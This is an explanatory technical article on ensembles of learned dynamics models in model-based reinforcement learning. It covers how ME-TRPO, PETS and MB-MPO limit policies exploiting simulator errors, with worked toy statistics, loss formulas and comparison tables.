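# Ensembles of learned dynamics models as a guard against policy exploitation

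## Why a policy trained in a learned simulator exploits its errors

Model-based reinforcement learning methods control a system, such as a robot, by first learning to predict how it moves and then practising on the predictions. This takes only computing time and avoids the hours and broken parts involved in practising on a robot. However, optimisation inside a learned simulator tends to settle on behaviour that looks rewarding because of the simulator's errors. In 2018, three methods tried to limit this problem by training several neural networks, called the members of an ensemble, on the same experience instead of just one. ME-TRPO trains a policy on randomly switched members, PETS plans with simulated particles spread over the members, and MB-MPO trains a policy to adapt to each member.

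### The model-based loop

A *state* is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, for a robot mostly joint angles and velocities. An *action* is the command to the motors at that moment, and a *reward* is a number that scores the step. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. The sum of rewards over an episode is the *return*, and the aim is a policy $\pi_\theta$ (with weights $\theta$) whose expected return is high:

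$$\eta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Model-free methods raise this number by trial and error in the environment itself. They often need millions of steps to do it, as Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, point out. Model-based methods run a loop instead. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced ME-TRPO, describe the plain version with a single network:

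1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store every transition (state, action, next state) in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$.
2. Fit a *dynamics model* $\hat f_\phi$, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, by minimising the average squared error $\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum \| s_{t+1} - \hat f_\phi(s_t, a_t) \|^2$.
3. Simulate trajectories by feeding the model's predictions back into it (these are *rollouts*), and adjust the policy to raise its return there. Stop when the predicted return $\hat\eta(\theta;\phi)$ stops rising.
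4. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Both groups assume that the reward function is known and learn only the dynamics. Any difference between a policy's expected return in the model and in the true environment therefore comes from errors in the learned dynamics.

Step 3 is also possible without a policy network. The controller of Nagabandi and colleagues draws a batch of random action sequences, simulates each one with the model, picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward and executes only its first action. It then observes the real next state and repeats the process. Engineers call this model predictive control. Re-planning at every step helps because a real observation replaces a bad prediction one step later, but the controller still relies on the model to choose every action.

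In the 2018 experiments, the "real environment" was MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies. Kurutach and colleagues used six standard MuJoCo robots: Swimmer, Snake, Hopper (one leg), Half Cheetah (a flat two-legged runner), Ant (four legs) and Humanoid. In most of these tasks, the reward is roughly forward speed minus a small penalty for motor effort. For Half Cheetah, the reward at each of 100 steps is forward velocity minus $0.05\|a\|^2$, where $a$ is the action. Legged robots are hard to model because velocities change abruptly when a foot hits the ground.

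Scores on these tasks are hard to compare between papers. In *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019) complain that researchers had been changing the reward functions, observations and episode lengths. They re-ran 11 model-based and 4 model-free algorithms on a common set of 18 tasks, starting from the OpenAI Gym collection. They also had to move Swimmer's velocity sensor, because no algorithm could solve the original task.

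### Where low prediction error stops helping

Checking the dynamics model on held-out data, as is standard in supervised learning, is sound for states like those in the dataset. Kurutach and colleagues set aside a third of the transitions and stopped training the network once its error on them stopped falling. But step 3 of the loop then changes the policy, and the new policy visits different states, which the check doesn't cover.

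In Half Cheetah, for example, the reward includes forward velocity, which the network predicts during a rollout. The network will predict too much speed for some of the many movements the robot has never tried. A policy update can therefore raise the predicted return either by making the cheetah faster or by moving it towards one of these overestimates, and the optimiser can't distinguish the two. Testing the network on the held-out set won't reveal the problem either, because the old policy never moved in these ways and the set contains no such transitions.

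This is *model exploitation*, in which a policy or planner scores well in the learned model because of the model's errors but badly in the real environment. The 2018 papers mostly use an older term, *model bias*, for the harm that model errors do to the policy. The older literature emphasizes overconfidence. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) traces model bias to picking one of many plausible models and treating it as certainly correct. By 2019 the term's meaning had changed, and Wang and colleagues use it for policies that exploit the model's deficiencies.

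Long rollouts make the problem worse. The network trains on one-step errors, but a rollout of 100 or 200 steps feeds each prediction into the next, so a small early error can carry the simulated robot into states where the network had no training data. Kurutach and colleagues tried to fix this by training on multi-step errors, but found no significant improvement in the policies.

Their most direct evidence of exploitation is a run of their own method on Swimmer with one network in place of the ensemble. By the end of each round of policy optimisation, the predicted return had risen while the real return was falling. Swimmer is only one task, and an easy one, but they also describe training with a single network on the harder robots as highly unstable. They also considered a guard borrowed from supervised learning, stopping the policy's training early based on tests from held-out starting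 states. They judged it insufficient because the same network computes the test score, so its errors tend to recur there.

The training loop corrects some of these errors, because a policy that exploits one fails when it returns to the real environment in step 1, and so collects data where the model was wrong. Nagabandi and colleagues retrain on fresh data partly to reduce the mismatch between the states in the dataset and the states the controller visits. Retraining repairs errors the policy has already run into, but the refitted network has errors elsewhere, and the next round optimises the policy on it extensively. In ME-TRPO, each cycle collects 3,000 real steps on most tasks, and each policy update then uses 50,000 simulated ones.

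### The best of 100 worthless policies

Part of the problem is statistical and would arise even if the model's errors were purely random. Suppose 100 policies all have a true return of 0, and the model's estimate of each return has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 is about 2.5 on average, so the return of the policy with the highest estimate is overestimated by about that much.

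More searching makes the illusion bigger, though slowly:

| Policies compared | Apparent return of the best | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0 |

If the policies do differ in quality, selection finds a better policy on average but still overestimates its return. If the true returns also vary with standard deviation 1, the best-looking of 100 policies has an estimated return of about 3.5, and its true return is on average half of that.

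The example is closer to a learned simulator if the errors differ in size. Suppose 50 of the 100 worthless policies stay near the data, where the model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 50 go to regions where it is 1. The highest estimate will be around 0.2 in the first group and around 2.2 in the second, so the policy that looks best will almost always come from the group for which the model is less accurate. Kurutach and colleagues describe the same tendency in policy optimisation, which steers towards regions where data is scarce and the model is inaccurate.

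Real policy search differs from the toy example in two ways. Similar policies share most of their errors, so 100 of them don't count as 100 independent tries, and gradient methods move towards a good estimate instead of sampling many policies and picking the best. Random-sampling planners are quite close to the toy example, though, because they draw many action sequences and keep the one with the best prediction, which is the same operation that produced the 2.5.

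### Ignorance and noise

A policy may exploit the model's errors where the model lacks data. Finding those regions requires separating two kinds of uncertainty in the model's predictions. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, and more data would remove it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the environment, which no amount of data removes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), which introduced PETS, bases its method on this distinction.

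*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes a $370 plastic robot arm that learned to stack foam blocks, and the arm illustrates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Its motors had some play, and a tap on the base made the gripper swing in a radius of about 2 cm. Repeating a command on such an arm puts the block in slightly different places, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because no amount of further study removes it. The fitted models estimated the noise, including camera errors, at 0.5 to 2 cm depending on the direction. If the arm has never reached to the far left, there is also epistemic uncertainty about where a far-left command will put the block, which a few tries would reduce to the level of the noise.

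Model exploitation comes from epistemic uncertainty, the model's lack of knowledge about the dynamics. Averaging over the arm's random wobble gives a fair estimate of what a command will achieve, but a confident guess about the far left may be wrong by any amount, and the error may raise the predicted reward. The MuJoCo tasks have little real randomness, and Kurutach and colleagues define the true dynamics as deterministic. However, they leave contact information out of the state for four of the six robots, so two states that look identical can lead to different next states, which the network cannot distinguish from noise.

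### What existed before 2018

The best-known early answer is PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011). It starts from the observation that many different dynamics functions fit a small dataset. A model that uses only one of them makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from the data, and its output doesn't show that they are arbitrary. PILCO instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that keeps a probability distribution over all the functions that fit. For every state and action, the Gaussian process returns a mean and a variance, and the variance grows with distance from the data. PILCO carries this uncertainty through the whole rollout. At each step, it passes a bell curve over states through the model and replaces the result with a new bell curve of the same mean and variance.

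Averaging over model uncertainty does not always lead a policy to avoid it, because the effect depends on the cost function. PILCO uses a cost that is low near the target and flat far away from it. Close to the target, a wide predicted distribution has a higher expected cost than a narrow one, so policy search avoids uncertainty. Far from the target, a wide distribution has the lower expected cost because it has some chance of reaching the low-cost region, and policy search then favors uncertain outcomes. Deisenroth and colleagues welcome this as automatic exploration.

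PILCO needed very little data. It learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience, and to balance a simulated unicycle with a 12-dimensional state from about 30 seconds. Deisenroth and colleagues also tested PILCO on a simulated version of the cart-pole task using only the Gaussian process's mean prediction, without its variance. The success rate fell from 94.52% to 0%.

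This result shows that ignoring epistemic uncertainty can prevent a policy from learning, but it doesn't show a policy exploiting model errors. According to the paper, random initial actions never get the pole near the upright position, so the variance-free model has to extrapolate, and its simulated trajectories end up far from the target. The cost is flat there, so the gradient vanishes and the policy stops learning.

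PILCO scales poorly because, with its standard approximation, the computation for one simulated step grows with the square of the number of data points and the square of the number of predicted dimensions. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to a faster sparse approximation after 300 points. Without the sparse approximation, ME-TRPO's first batch of 3,000 steps would already make each simulated step take 100 times as much computation as it did at 300 points. The usual Gaussian-process kernels also assume smooth dynamics, which Chua and colleagues consider a poor fit for robots that make and break contact.

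In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, PILCO needed 120 hours for 200,000 steps on a simple two-dimensional reaching task, while ME-TRPO took under 5 hours. On Half Cheetah, PILCO scored −42, compared with −288 for random actions and 3,639 for MB-MPO. But PILCO scored below random actions on the benchmark's CartPole, a small task of the kind it was designed for, so something other than dimensionality must have gone wrong in that implementation or its settings. The benchmark therefore probably overstates the newer methods' advantage slightly.

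Neural networks can handle large datasets, so the natural next step was a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its weights and therefore over possible dynamics. Gal and colleagues used one in PILCO in 2016, but Nagabandi and colleagues note that the published results covered only the cart-pole swing-up task. Depeweg and colleagues trained policies over many models sampled from such a network. According to Kurutach and colleagues, that method had been shown to work only on a fixed dataset collected beforehand, which limited it to tasks where random exploration collects all the data the model needs.

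In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) studied hand-written simulators and observed that deep networks are "remarkably proficient at exploiting any systematic regularities in a simulator". They trained each Hopper policy on a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9) and tested it on others. Even slightly different masses made the robot fall over. EPOpt instead draws a new simulator for every episode, with the mass varying around 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and updates the policy only on the worst 10% of episodes. The resulting policy worked at nearly every mass they tested, with almost no loss of performance.

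EPOpt already trains a policy on an ensemble of simulators, with encouraging results. But its simulators differ in quantities that a person chose to vary, such as mass, friction and joint damping. A learned dynamics model has no separate parameter for torso mass, and its errors can take any form, so it wasn't obvious that the same method would work with learned models.

Nagabandi and colleagues instead used a single deterministic network with no estimate of uncertainty. They planned by sampling random action sequences and re-planning constantly, and handled tasks with up to 49 state dimensions. The controller learned effective gaits quickly, but its performance levelled off below that of model-free methods, which they attributed to model bias. To overcome this, they trained a policy network to imitate the planner and then continued with model-free learning in the environment. This needed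 3 to 5 times fewer samples than model-free learning from scratch.

The benchmark gives a rough idea of how much a single learned model can lower a planner's score. Wang and colleagues ran the same random-sampling planner with a learned model and with MuJoCo's true dynamics. On Ant, it scored 536 with the learned model and 2,709 with the true dynamics, while random actions scored 474. On Half Cheetah, the scores were 421 and 816. On Hopper, the true dynamics made almost no difference (−2,492 against −2,467), but a stronger planner using them reached 3,232, so weak search limited the score there. These gaps reflect all the harm done by model errors, including exploitation.

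## How an ensemble is built and why averaging over it makes an exploit pay less

Five networks trained on the same experience mostly agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little. A policy that exploits one network's overestimate gains nothing from the other four unless they overestimate too. The protection therefore depends on the networks making different errors.

### What makes the members differ

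Kurutach and colleagues train every model in the ME-TRPO ensemble on the same transitions. The models differ only because each starts from its own random weights and draws its mini-batches (the groups of 1,000 transitions used for each weight update) in its own random order. If the initial weights and the order were also the same, training would produce identical networks.

This is enough to produce different networks because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions elsewhere, and the starting point strongly influences which setting training reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that training from new random weights makes networks' predictions less correlated than popular methods that sample variations around one trained solution.

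PETS also trains each of its five members on its own bootstrap sample, made by drawing $N$ transitions with replacement from the $N$ recorded so far. A given transition is absent from all $N$ draws with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, which is close to $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ for large $N$. Each member therefore trains on about 63% of the distinct transitions, some of them several times. With 3,000 recorded transitions, that is about 1,900 per member, and any two members share about 1,200.

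Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018) introduced MB-MPO in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*. Each of its five networks trains on a random 80% of the transitions and uses the other 20% to decide when to stop. These subsets overlap more than bootstraps do, and their effect fades over time because the method draws new subsets in every iteration but continues from the previous weights. After three iterations, a member has trained on 99% of the first batch at some point. For older data, the remaining differences between members must come mostly from the initial weights and the order of training.

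Most of this method comes from two 2016 papers. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) tried to improve exploration in Atari games. Their network has ten output branches, or heads, each of which separately estimates how much reward every action will bring. The agent picks one head at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. They planned to train each head on its own share of the data, but the size of the share barely affected the scores, so they gave every head all the data.

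Osband and colleagues found this strange, and one of their explanations doesn't apply to dynamics models. In their method, each head partly generates its own training targets, so small initial differences can grow. The members of a dynamics ensemble all fit the same recorded next states, which makes their predictions more alike wherever there is data.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the design that PETS follows most closely. They train several networks, five by default, each of which outputs a mean and a variance, and treat them as an equally weighted mixture. They trained every network on the whole dataset because bootstrapping made their results worse. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) had already reported the same effect for image classifiers. In that paper, training on 31,500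 distinct images, about 63% of the original set, with no duplicates lowered accuracy about as much as bootstrapping did, so bootstrapping hurt mainly because it left out distinct examples.

The bootstrap may be worth using when data is scarce and noisy. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compared 50 networks trained on identical targets with 50 trained on targets with freshly simulated noise. Below 5,000 data points, most of the variance between networks came from noise in the targets, which new initial weights alone don't capture. ME-TRPO's first batch of 3,000 steps is in this range. But the MuJoCo tasks have little randomness, so skipping the bootstrap probably hurts ME-TRPO less there than it would on a real robot with noisy sensors.

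Both designs are still in use. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the bootstrapped probabilistic ensemble as a particularly successful architecture. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead trains 100 networks independently on one fixed dataset and draws its ensemble from them.

### The two training losses

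ME-TRPO and MB-MPO use deterministic networks, which output one predicted next state. Member $k$ minimises the same squared error as the single network in the plain loop, $\| s_{t+1} - \hat f_{\phi_k}(s_t,a_t)\|^2$, averaged over its training set, which in ME-TRPO is the same for every member. A network trained this way learns the average outcome but not how widely outcomes scatter around it.

PETS uses probabilistic networks, which output a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every number in the next state. For one such number, the loss on a single transition is

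$$\frac{(s_{t+1}-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2$$

Apart from constants, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a normal distribution with that mean and variance gives to the observed next state. Dividing by the variance penalizes errors more when the predicted variance is small, and the logarithm penalizes large variances. For an error of 0.2, whose square is 0.04, the loss is lowest at a variance of 0.04, where it equals −2.2. It rises to −0.6 at a variance of 0.01 and to −1.6 at 0.16.

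The network therefore learns to predict a large variance for inputs where the recorded outcomes vary widely. This variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty. If the training data contain only a few transitions in some region and the network fits them closely, the same loss trains it to predict a small variance there, even if its predictions for nearby inputs are inaccurate.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared two estimates of uncertainty, the spread among networks trained with squared error and a variance that a network learns to predict. On 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, they found the learned variance clearly better. Combining several networks that each learn a variance improved the estimate further, especially far from the data. The noise in that toy problem was large, so the result is weaker evidence against the squared-error networks that ME-TRPO and MB-MPO use on nearly deterministic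 simulated robots.

| Method | What differs between members | Network output | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| ME-TRPO | Initial weights, mini-batch order | Next state | 5, 10 and 20 compared |
| PETS | Initial weights, bootstrap | Mean and variance | 5 |
| MB-MPO | Initial weights, random 80% of the data | Next state | 5 |

### Why PETS bounds the predicted variance

The Gaussian loss is computed only on recorded transitions, so training doesn't constrain the variance output away from them. Chua and colleagues found that it occasionally fell to zero or grew towards infinity at states the network had not seen. A Gaussian process doesn't have this problem, because its variance changes smoothly and stays bounded.

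Both failures affect a planner that simulates next states by sampling from the predicted bell curve. If the variance collapses, every sample is the same, as with a deterministic network. If the variance explodes, the samples scatter over states the robot could never reach, and the planner scores the action using the rewards it computes for those states.

PETS keeps the variance within the range found on the training data. The network outputs the logarithm of the variance, $\ell$, and the method passes it through two smooth limits:

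$$\ell' = \ell_{\max} - \text{softplus}(\ell_{\max} - \ell), \qquad \ell'' = \ell_{\min} + \text{softplus}(\ell' - \ell_{\min})$$

Here $\text{softplus}(x) = \log(1+e^x)$, which is close to 0 for very negative $x$ and close to $x$ for large positive $x$. Suppose the upper limit on the log variance is 0, which corresponds to a variance of 1. A raw output of 5 would mean a variance of 148, but the upper limit reduces it to 0.99. A raw output of −5 is almost unchanged. The lower limit works the same way at the other end. Both limits are learned, with a small penalty that keeps them from drifting beyond the variances in the training data.

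Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added a minimum variance of about $10^{-6}$ for numerical stability. This keeps the variance from reaching zero but doesn't stop it from becoming extremely large.

Bounding the variance makes it harmless away from the data, but not a reliable sign of whether a movement is unfamiliar. An unfamiliar movement may still get a small variance, because small values are within the permitted range. PETS therefore has to detect unfamiliar movements from the differences between its members' predictions.

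### Splitting the variance of one step

If each member outputs both a mean and a variance, the total variance of their combined prediction splits into two parts. Suppose five members predict a robot's forward velocity after the same action, with means of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 and a variance of 0.05 each.

The average prediction is 1.0. The members' means differ from it by 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, and the average of the squared differences is 0.02. This is the part due to disagreement. The average of the members' own variances is 0.05, which is the part due to noise:

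$$\underbrace{0.07}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2}_{0.05\ \text{(noise)}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{0.02\ \text{(disagreement)}}$$

This identity is the law of total variance. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, use its multivariate form to replace the ensemble with a single Gaussian, and they interpret the two terms as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

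More data should pull the five means together and shrink the disagreement term from 0.02 towards zero, while the noise term stays at 0.05. Far from the data, the means might be ten times as far apart, at 1, 2, 0, 3 and −1. The disagreement term would then be 2.0, or 40 times the noise term. ME-TRPO and MB-MPO use deterministic members, which have no noise term, so their ensembles give only the disagreement. If the environment is noisy, some of that disagreement will come from members fitting the noise differently.

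The split is exact, but disagreement is not guaranteed to track prediction error, because it measures how far the members' predictions are from each other, not from the truth. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), for instance, disagreement ranked prediction errors well near the task policy's behaviour but hardly at all under random actions.

### The best of 100 policies, with five members

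Averaging over members also makes the illusion from the earlier toy example smaller. There, a single model's errors had a standard deviation of 1, and the best-looking of 100 worthless policies seemed to have a return of 2.5. Now suppose $K$ members each estimate every policy's return, and the score is the average of their estimates. Let $r$ be the correlation between two members' errors for the same policy. The variance of the average error is then

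$$r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

The formula follows from adding up the covariances of all $K^2$ pairs of members. Each of the $K$ pairs that match a member with itself contributes a variance of 1, and each of the other $K(K-1)$ pairs contributes $r$. Dividing the sum by $K^2$ gives the formula. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) proves the same identity for ensembles of decision trees trained on one dataset.

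The illusory gain is 2.5 times the square root of this variance. With five members and $r = 0$, the variance is 0.2 and the gain falls to about 1.1. With $r = 0.5$, the variance is 0.6 and the gain falls only to 1.9.

| Members | Gain at $r = 0$ | Gain at $r = 0.5$ | Gain at $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

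At $r = 0.5$, the gain cannot fall below about 1.8, however many members the ensemble has, because averaging does not remove the half of the error variance that the members share. Five members achieve most of the possible reduction, and going from five to 20 lowers the gain much less than making the members' errors less alike.

Some correlation is hard to avoid because the members learn from the same trajectories and so lack data in the same places. They usually also have the same architecture and inputs, so when the state leaves out contact information, as it does for four of ME-TRPO's six robots, every member lacks it. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) shows that averaging randomised models does not change their bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging over all the random choices in training. New random weights therefore cannot remove an error that the data or the architecture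 causes in every network.

Disagreement among the members doesn't reveal this shared error either. With five members and $r = 0.5$, shared error makes up 83% of the variance of the average (0.5 out of 0.6). In this toy model, where errors are normally distributed, the members disagree no more about the best-looking policy than about any other.

Averaging improves the choice of policy when the candidates differ in quality. If the true returns also vary with standard deviation 1, the policy with the highest predicted return under a single model has a true return of about 1.8 on average. Averaging over five members raises this to 2.0 at $r = 0.5$ and 2.3 at $r = 0$. A perfect model would give 2.5.

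But averaging doesn't steer the search away from poorly modelled regions. In the earlier version with 50 worthless policies near the data and 50 away from it, averaging over five members with $r = 0.5$ shrinks the errors of both groups by the same factor. The highest estimate away from the data falls from 2.2 to about 1.7, and the highest near the data is still about 0.2. The best-looking policy therefore still almost always comes from the region with little data.

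### An average with no penalty

All three methods optimise an average over the ensemble. ME-TRPO trains on the average return of rollouts simulated by randomly chosen members. PETS simulates several copies of the robot, called particles, and scores an action sequence by summing their average reward over the steps. MB-MPO adapts the policy to each member separately, then maximises the average return of the adapted policies. None of them penalises disagreement itself, so disagreement between members lowers a policy's score only if some of them predict lower rewards.

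Both the size of an exploit and the number of members that contain it therefore matter. Suppose an ordinary gait returns 10 in the real environment and in every member, while four other policies exploit model errors and return only 4 in the real environment. The spread in this table is the standard deviation across members.

| Policy | Return in each of the five members | Average | Average minus spread | True return |
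|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gait | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Modest exploit of one member | 30, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 9.2 | −1.2 | 4 |
| Lucrative exploit of one member | 50, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 13.2 | −5.2 | 4 |
| Exploit of an error in three members | 20, 20, 20, 4, 4 | 13.6 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Exploit of an error in all five | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |

A policy trained on the first member alone would favor the modest exploit, because that member predicts a return of 30 for it and 10 for the ordinary gait. Averaging over all five members protects against this by lowering the exploit's predicted return to 9.2, while the gait's stays at 10. But an exploit with a predicted return of 50 in one member still beats the gait, even though the other four members predict a poor result. For a one-member exploit to beat the gait, that member's prediction must exceed 34 in an ensemble of five and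 124 in an ensemble of 20, compared with 10 for a single network. Adding members raises this threshold but doesn't rule out such exploits.

The size of a false return depends on the task and on how far the rollouts stray from the data. If the reward is forward velocity, a network that predicts an absurdly high speed can produce an almost unlimited return. If the reward is bounded, no single network can contribute more than the maximum, so averaging protects much better.

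Subtracting the spread would reject the first three exploits in the table but not the last, because the members agree on it. A worst-case rule like EPOpt's, which trains on the worst 10% of episodes, would also have rejected a policy that scores 4 in most members. Both rules also reject good policies on which the members happen to disagree. ME-TRPO separately stops a round of training when the policy improves in too few members. This may catch an exploit of a single member, but the policy is still trained to raise a plain average score.

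Later methods often act directly on disagreement between ensemble members. Frauenknecht and colleagues list approaches that down-weight, penalise or discard predictions with high epistemic uncertainty. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rollout ends when the predictions of any two members differ by more than a set threshold. Without this cut-off, the method performed worse than its own baseline on Reacher, a simulated arm task. This result comes from one task and a different planner, so it doesn't show how much a cut-off would have improved the 2018 methods.

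### When the averaging argument is exact

The payoff table assumes that every policy has a definite return in each member. This is true of fixed-member rollouts, in which one member simulates the trajectory from start to end. If each member simulates an equal share of the rollouts, the expected score is exactly the average of the members' returns:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\eta(\theta;\phi_k)$$

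The gradient is also an average over the members. If a change to the policy raises the predicted return under only one of five members and makes no difference under the others, the gradient toward that change is a fifth as large as it would be under that member alone.

MB-MPO and one variant of PETS use the same member throughout each rollout. ME-TRPO picks a random member at every step, so its rollouts mix the members' dynamics and the table describes it only loosely. Switching members may break up an exploit that needs several steps in the same member, but it also adds randomness that the environment doesn't have.

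Kurutach and colleagues tried fixed-member rollouts in ME-TRPO with five members and found that the policy could still overfit to one or more of them. This can happen because, under a plain average, one member's large enough overestimate of the return can outweigh the poor returns predicted by the other four.

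## ME-TRPO: training a policy on randomly switched models

Kurutach and colleagues presented ME-TRPO at ICLR in 2018. It keeps the plain model-based loop but replaces the single network with an ensemble. It updates the policy with a model-free optimiser, which uses the networks only as simulators and doesn't need gradients through them. It uses a vote among the ensemble's members to decide when to end a round of policy training.

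### One iteration

1. Run the policy in the real environment for 3,000 steps (6,000 for Humanoid) and add the transitions to the dataset.
2. Train all $K$ networks on the dataset with the squared-error loss. Each has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and predicts the change in state. Training stops when the error on the held-out third of the data hasn't fallen for 25 passes.
3. Simulate 50,000 steps with the current policy. At every step, draw one member at random and use its prediction as the next state.
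4. Update the policy once on these simulated trajectories.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. After every fifth update, test the policy in each member separately, and go back to step 1 if too few members have predicted an improvement for too long.

On Half Cheetah, 3,000 real steps make only 30 episodes, so Kurutach and colleagues add noise to vary them. The policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, and the method picks a standard deviation between 0 and 3 at random for each real episode, so episodes range from following the policy almost exactly to being mostly noise. The method also perturbs the policy's weights, with larger perturbations for weights that changed more since the previous round. The noise spreads the data over more of the movements that the next policy might try, which probably reduces exploitation somewhat even without an ensemble.

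The rollouts in step 3 follow

$$s_{t+1} = \hat f_{\phi_{k_t}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad k_t \text{ drawn uniformly from } \{1,\dots,K\} \text{ at every step}$$

With five members, each predicts about 20 steps of a 100-step rollout, and the same member is used for 1.25 steps in a row on average. If an exploit works only if one particular member predicts four steps in a row, the chance of that happening from any given step is $(1/5)^4$, or 1 in 625. Kurutach and colleagues found this random switching the most robust of six ways to simulate from the ensemble.

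Switching models protects less against errors that the policy can exploit in a single step. Each network predicts a change in state, so if one member adds too much forward speed, the next member starts from the inflated speed and adds its own change. The robot loses the extra speed only if later members predict that it slows down, and they may have been trained on little data at such speeds.

### What the trust region limits

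Step 4 uses TRPO as its optimiser, from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015). TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy by capping the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies' action distributions. The limit is there because TRPO estimates an update's benefit using states that the old policy visited, so the estimate is reliable only for policies close to the old one.

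$$\text{maximise the estimated improvement, subject to } \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big)\right] \le \delta$$

ME-TRPO sets $\delta = 0.01$. For a policy with one motor command and a fixed standard deviation, this allows the average command to move by about 0.14 standard deviations per update. Kurutach and colleagues also tried two other model-free optimisers, vanilla policy gradient and PPO (a later relative of TRPO), but TRPO gave the best results.

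By limiting the size of each update, the trust region can delay model exploitation but not prevent it. It keeps each policy close to the previous one, but not to the policy that collected the real data. After 25 updates in the same direction, the average command in this example could have moved by 3.5 standard deviations, far enough to reach movements that no member has data on.

### The vote that ends a round

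ME-TRPO therefore needs another way to decide when to stop. At each check, it computes the share of members in which the policy has improved:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat\eta(\theta_{\text{new}};\phi_k) > \hat\eta(\theta_{\text{old}};\phi_k)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\hat\eta(\theta;\phi_k)$ is the return that member $k$ predicts for a policy with weights $\theta$. A check succeeds if the share exceeds 70%. With five members, an improvement in four (80%) is enough and an improvement in three (60%) is not. Here are two invented candidates:

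| Policy | Predicted return in each of the five members | Average | Improved in | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 10, 11, 9, 12, 10 | 10.4 | | |
| Candidate A | 12, 12, 11, 13, 8 | 11.2 | 4 of 5 | Succeeds |
| Candidate B | 30, 12, 11, 11, 8 | 14.4 | 3 of 5 | Fails |

Candidate B has the higher average, but most of its gain comes from one member's prediction of 30. The vote partly corrects for the way a single member can dominate a plain average, because it counts a huge overestimate in one network no more than a small one. But the vote also ignores the size of losses, so a candidate that gains 0.1 in four members and collapses in the fifth would pass, even though its average would fall.

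Kurutach and colleagues end the round only when the policy has failed for 25 updates, or five checks, to give it a chance to recover. Meanwhile, the policy continues to train on new rollouts from the same ensemble members. The paper's pseudocode has no step that restores the policy from before the failed checks, so the next batch of real data may come from a policy that has had 25 updates of doubtful value.

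The vote is also noisy with five members. Suppose a change to the policy has no real effect, and each member independently predicts an improvement or a decline with equal probability. Four or more of the five will predict an improvement in 19% of checks. With 20 members, at least 15 have to agree, which happens by chance in 2% of checks. These figures understate how often the rule passes a change with no real effect, because the members' errors are correlated and the updates push the policy towards higher predicted returns in the same members that vote.

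### Swimmer with one network

With $K=1$, both uses of the ensemble disappear, because the same network predicts every step of a rollout and the vote succeeds whenever that network predicts an improvement. Kurutach and colleagues ran this version on Swimmer, a jointed chain that moves through a fluid, and the predicted return rose in each round while the real return fell.

The policy was still trained with TRPO, so the result confirms that a trust region alone is not enough to prevent exploitation. Swimmer is a relatively easy task whose state doesn't lack contact information, so exploitation can occur even when the robot is not especially hard to model.

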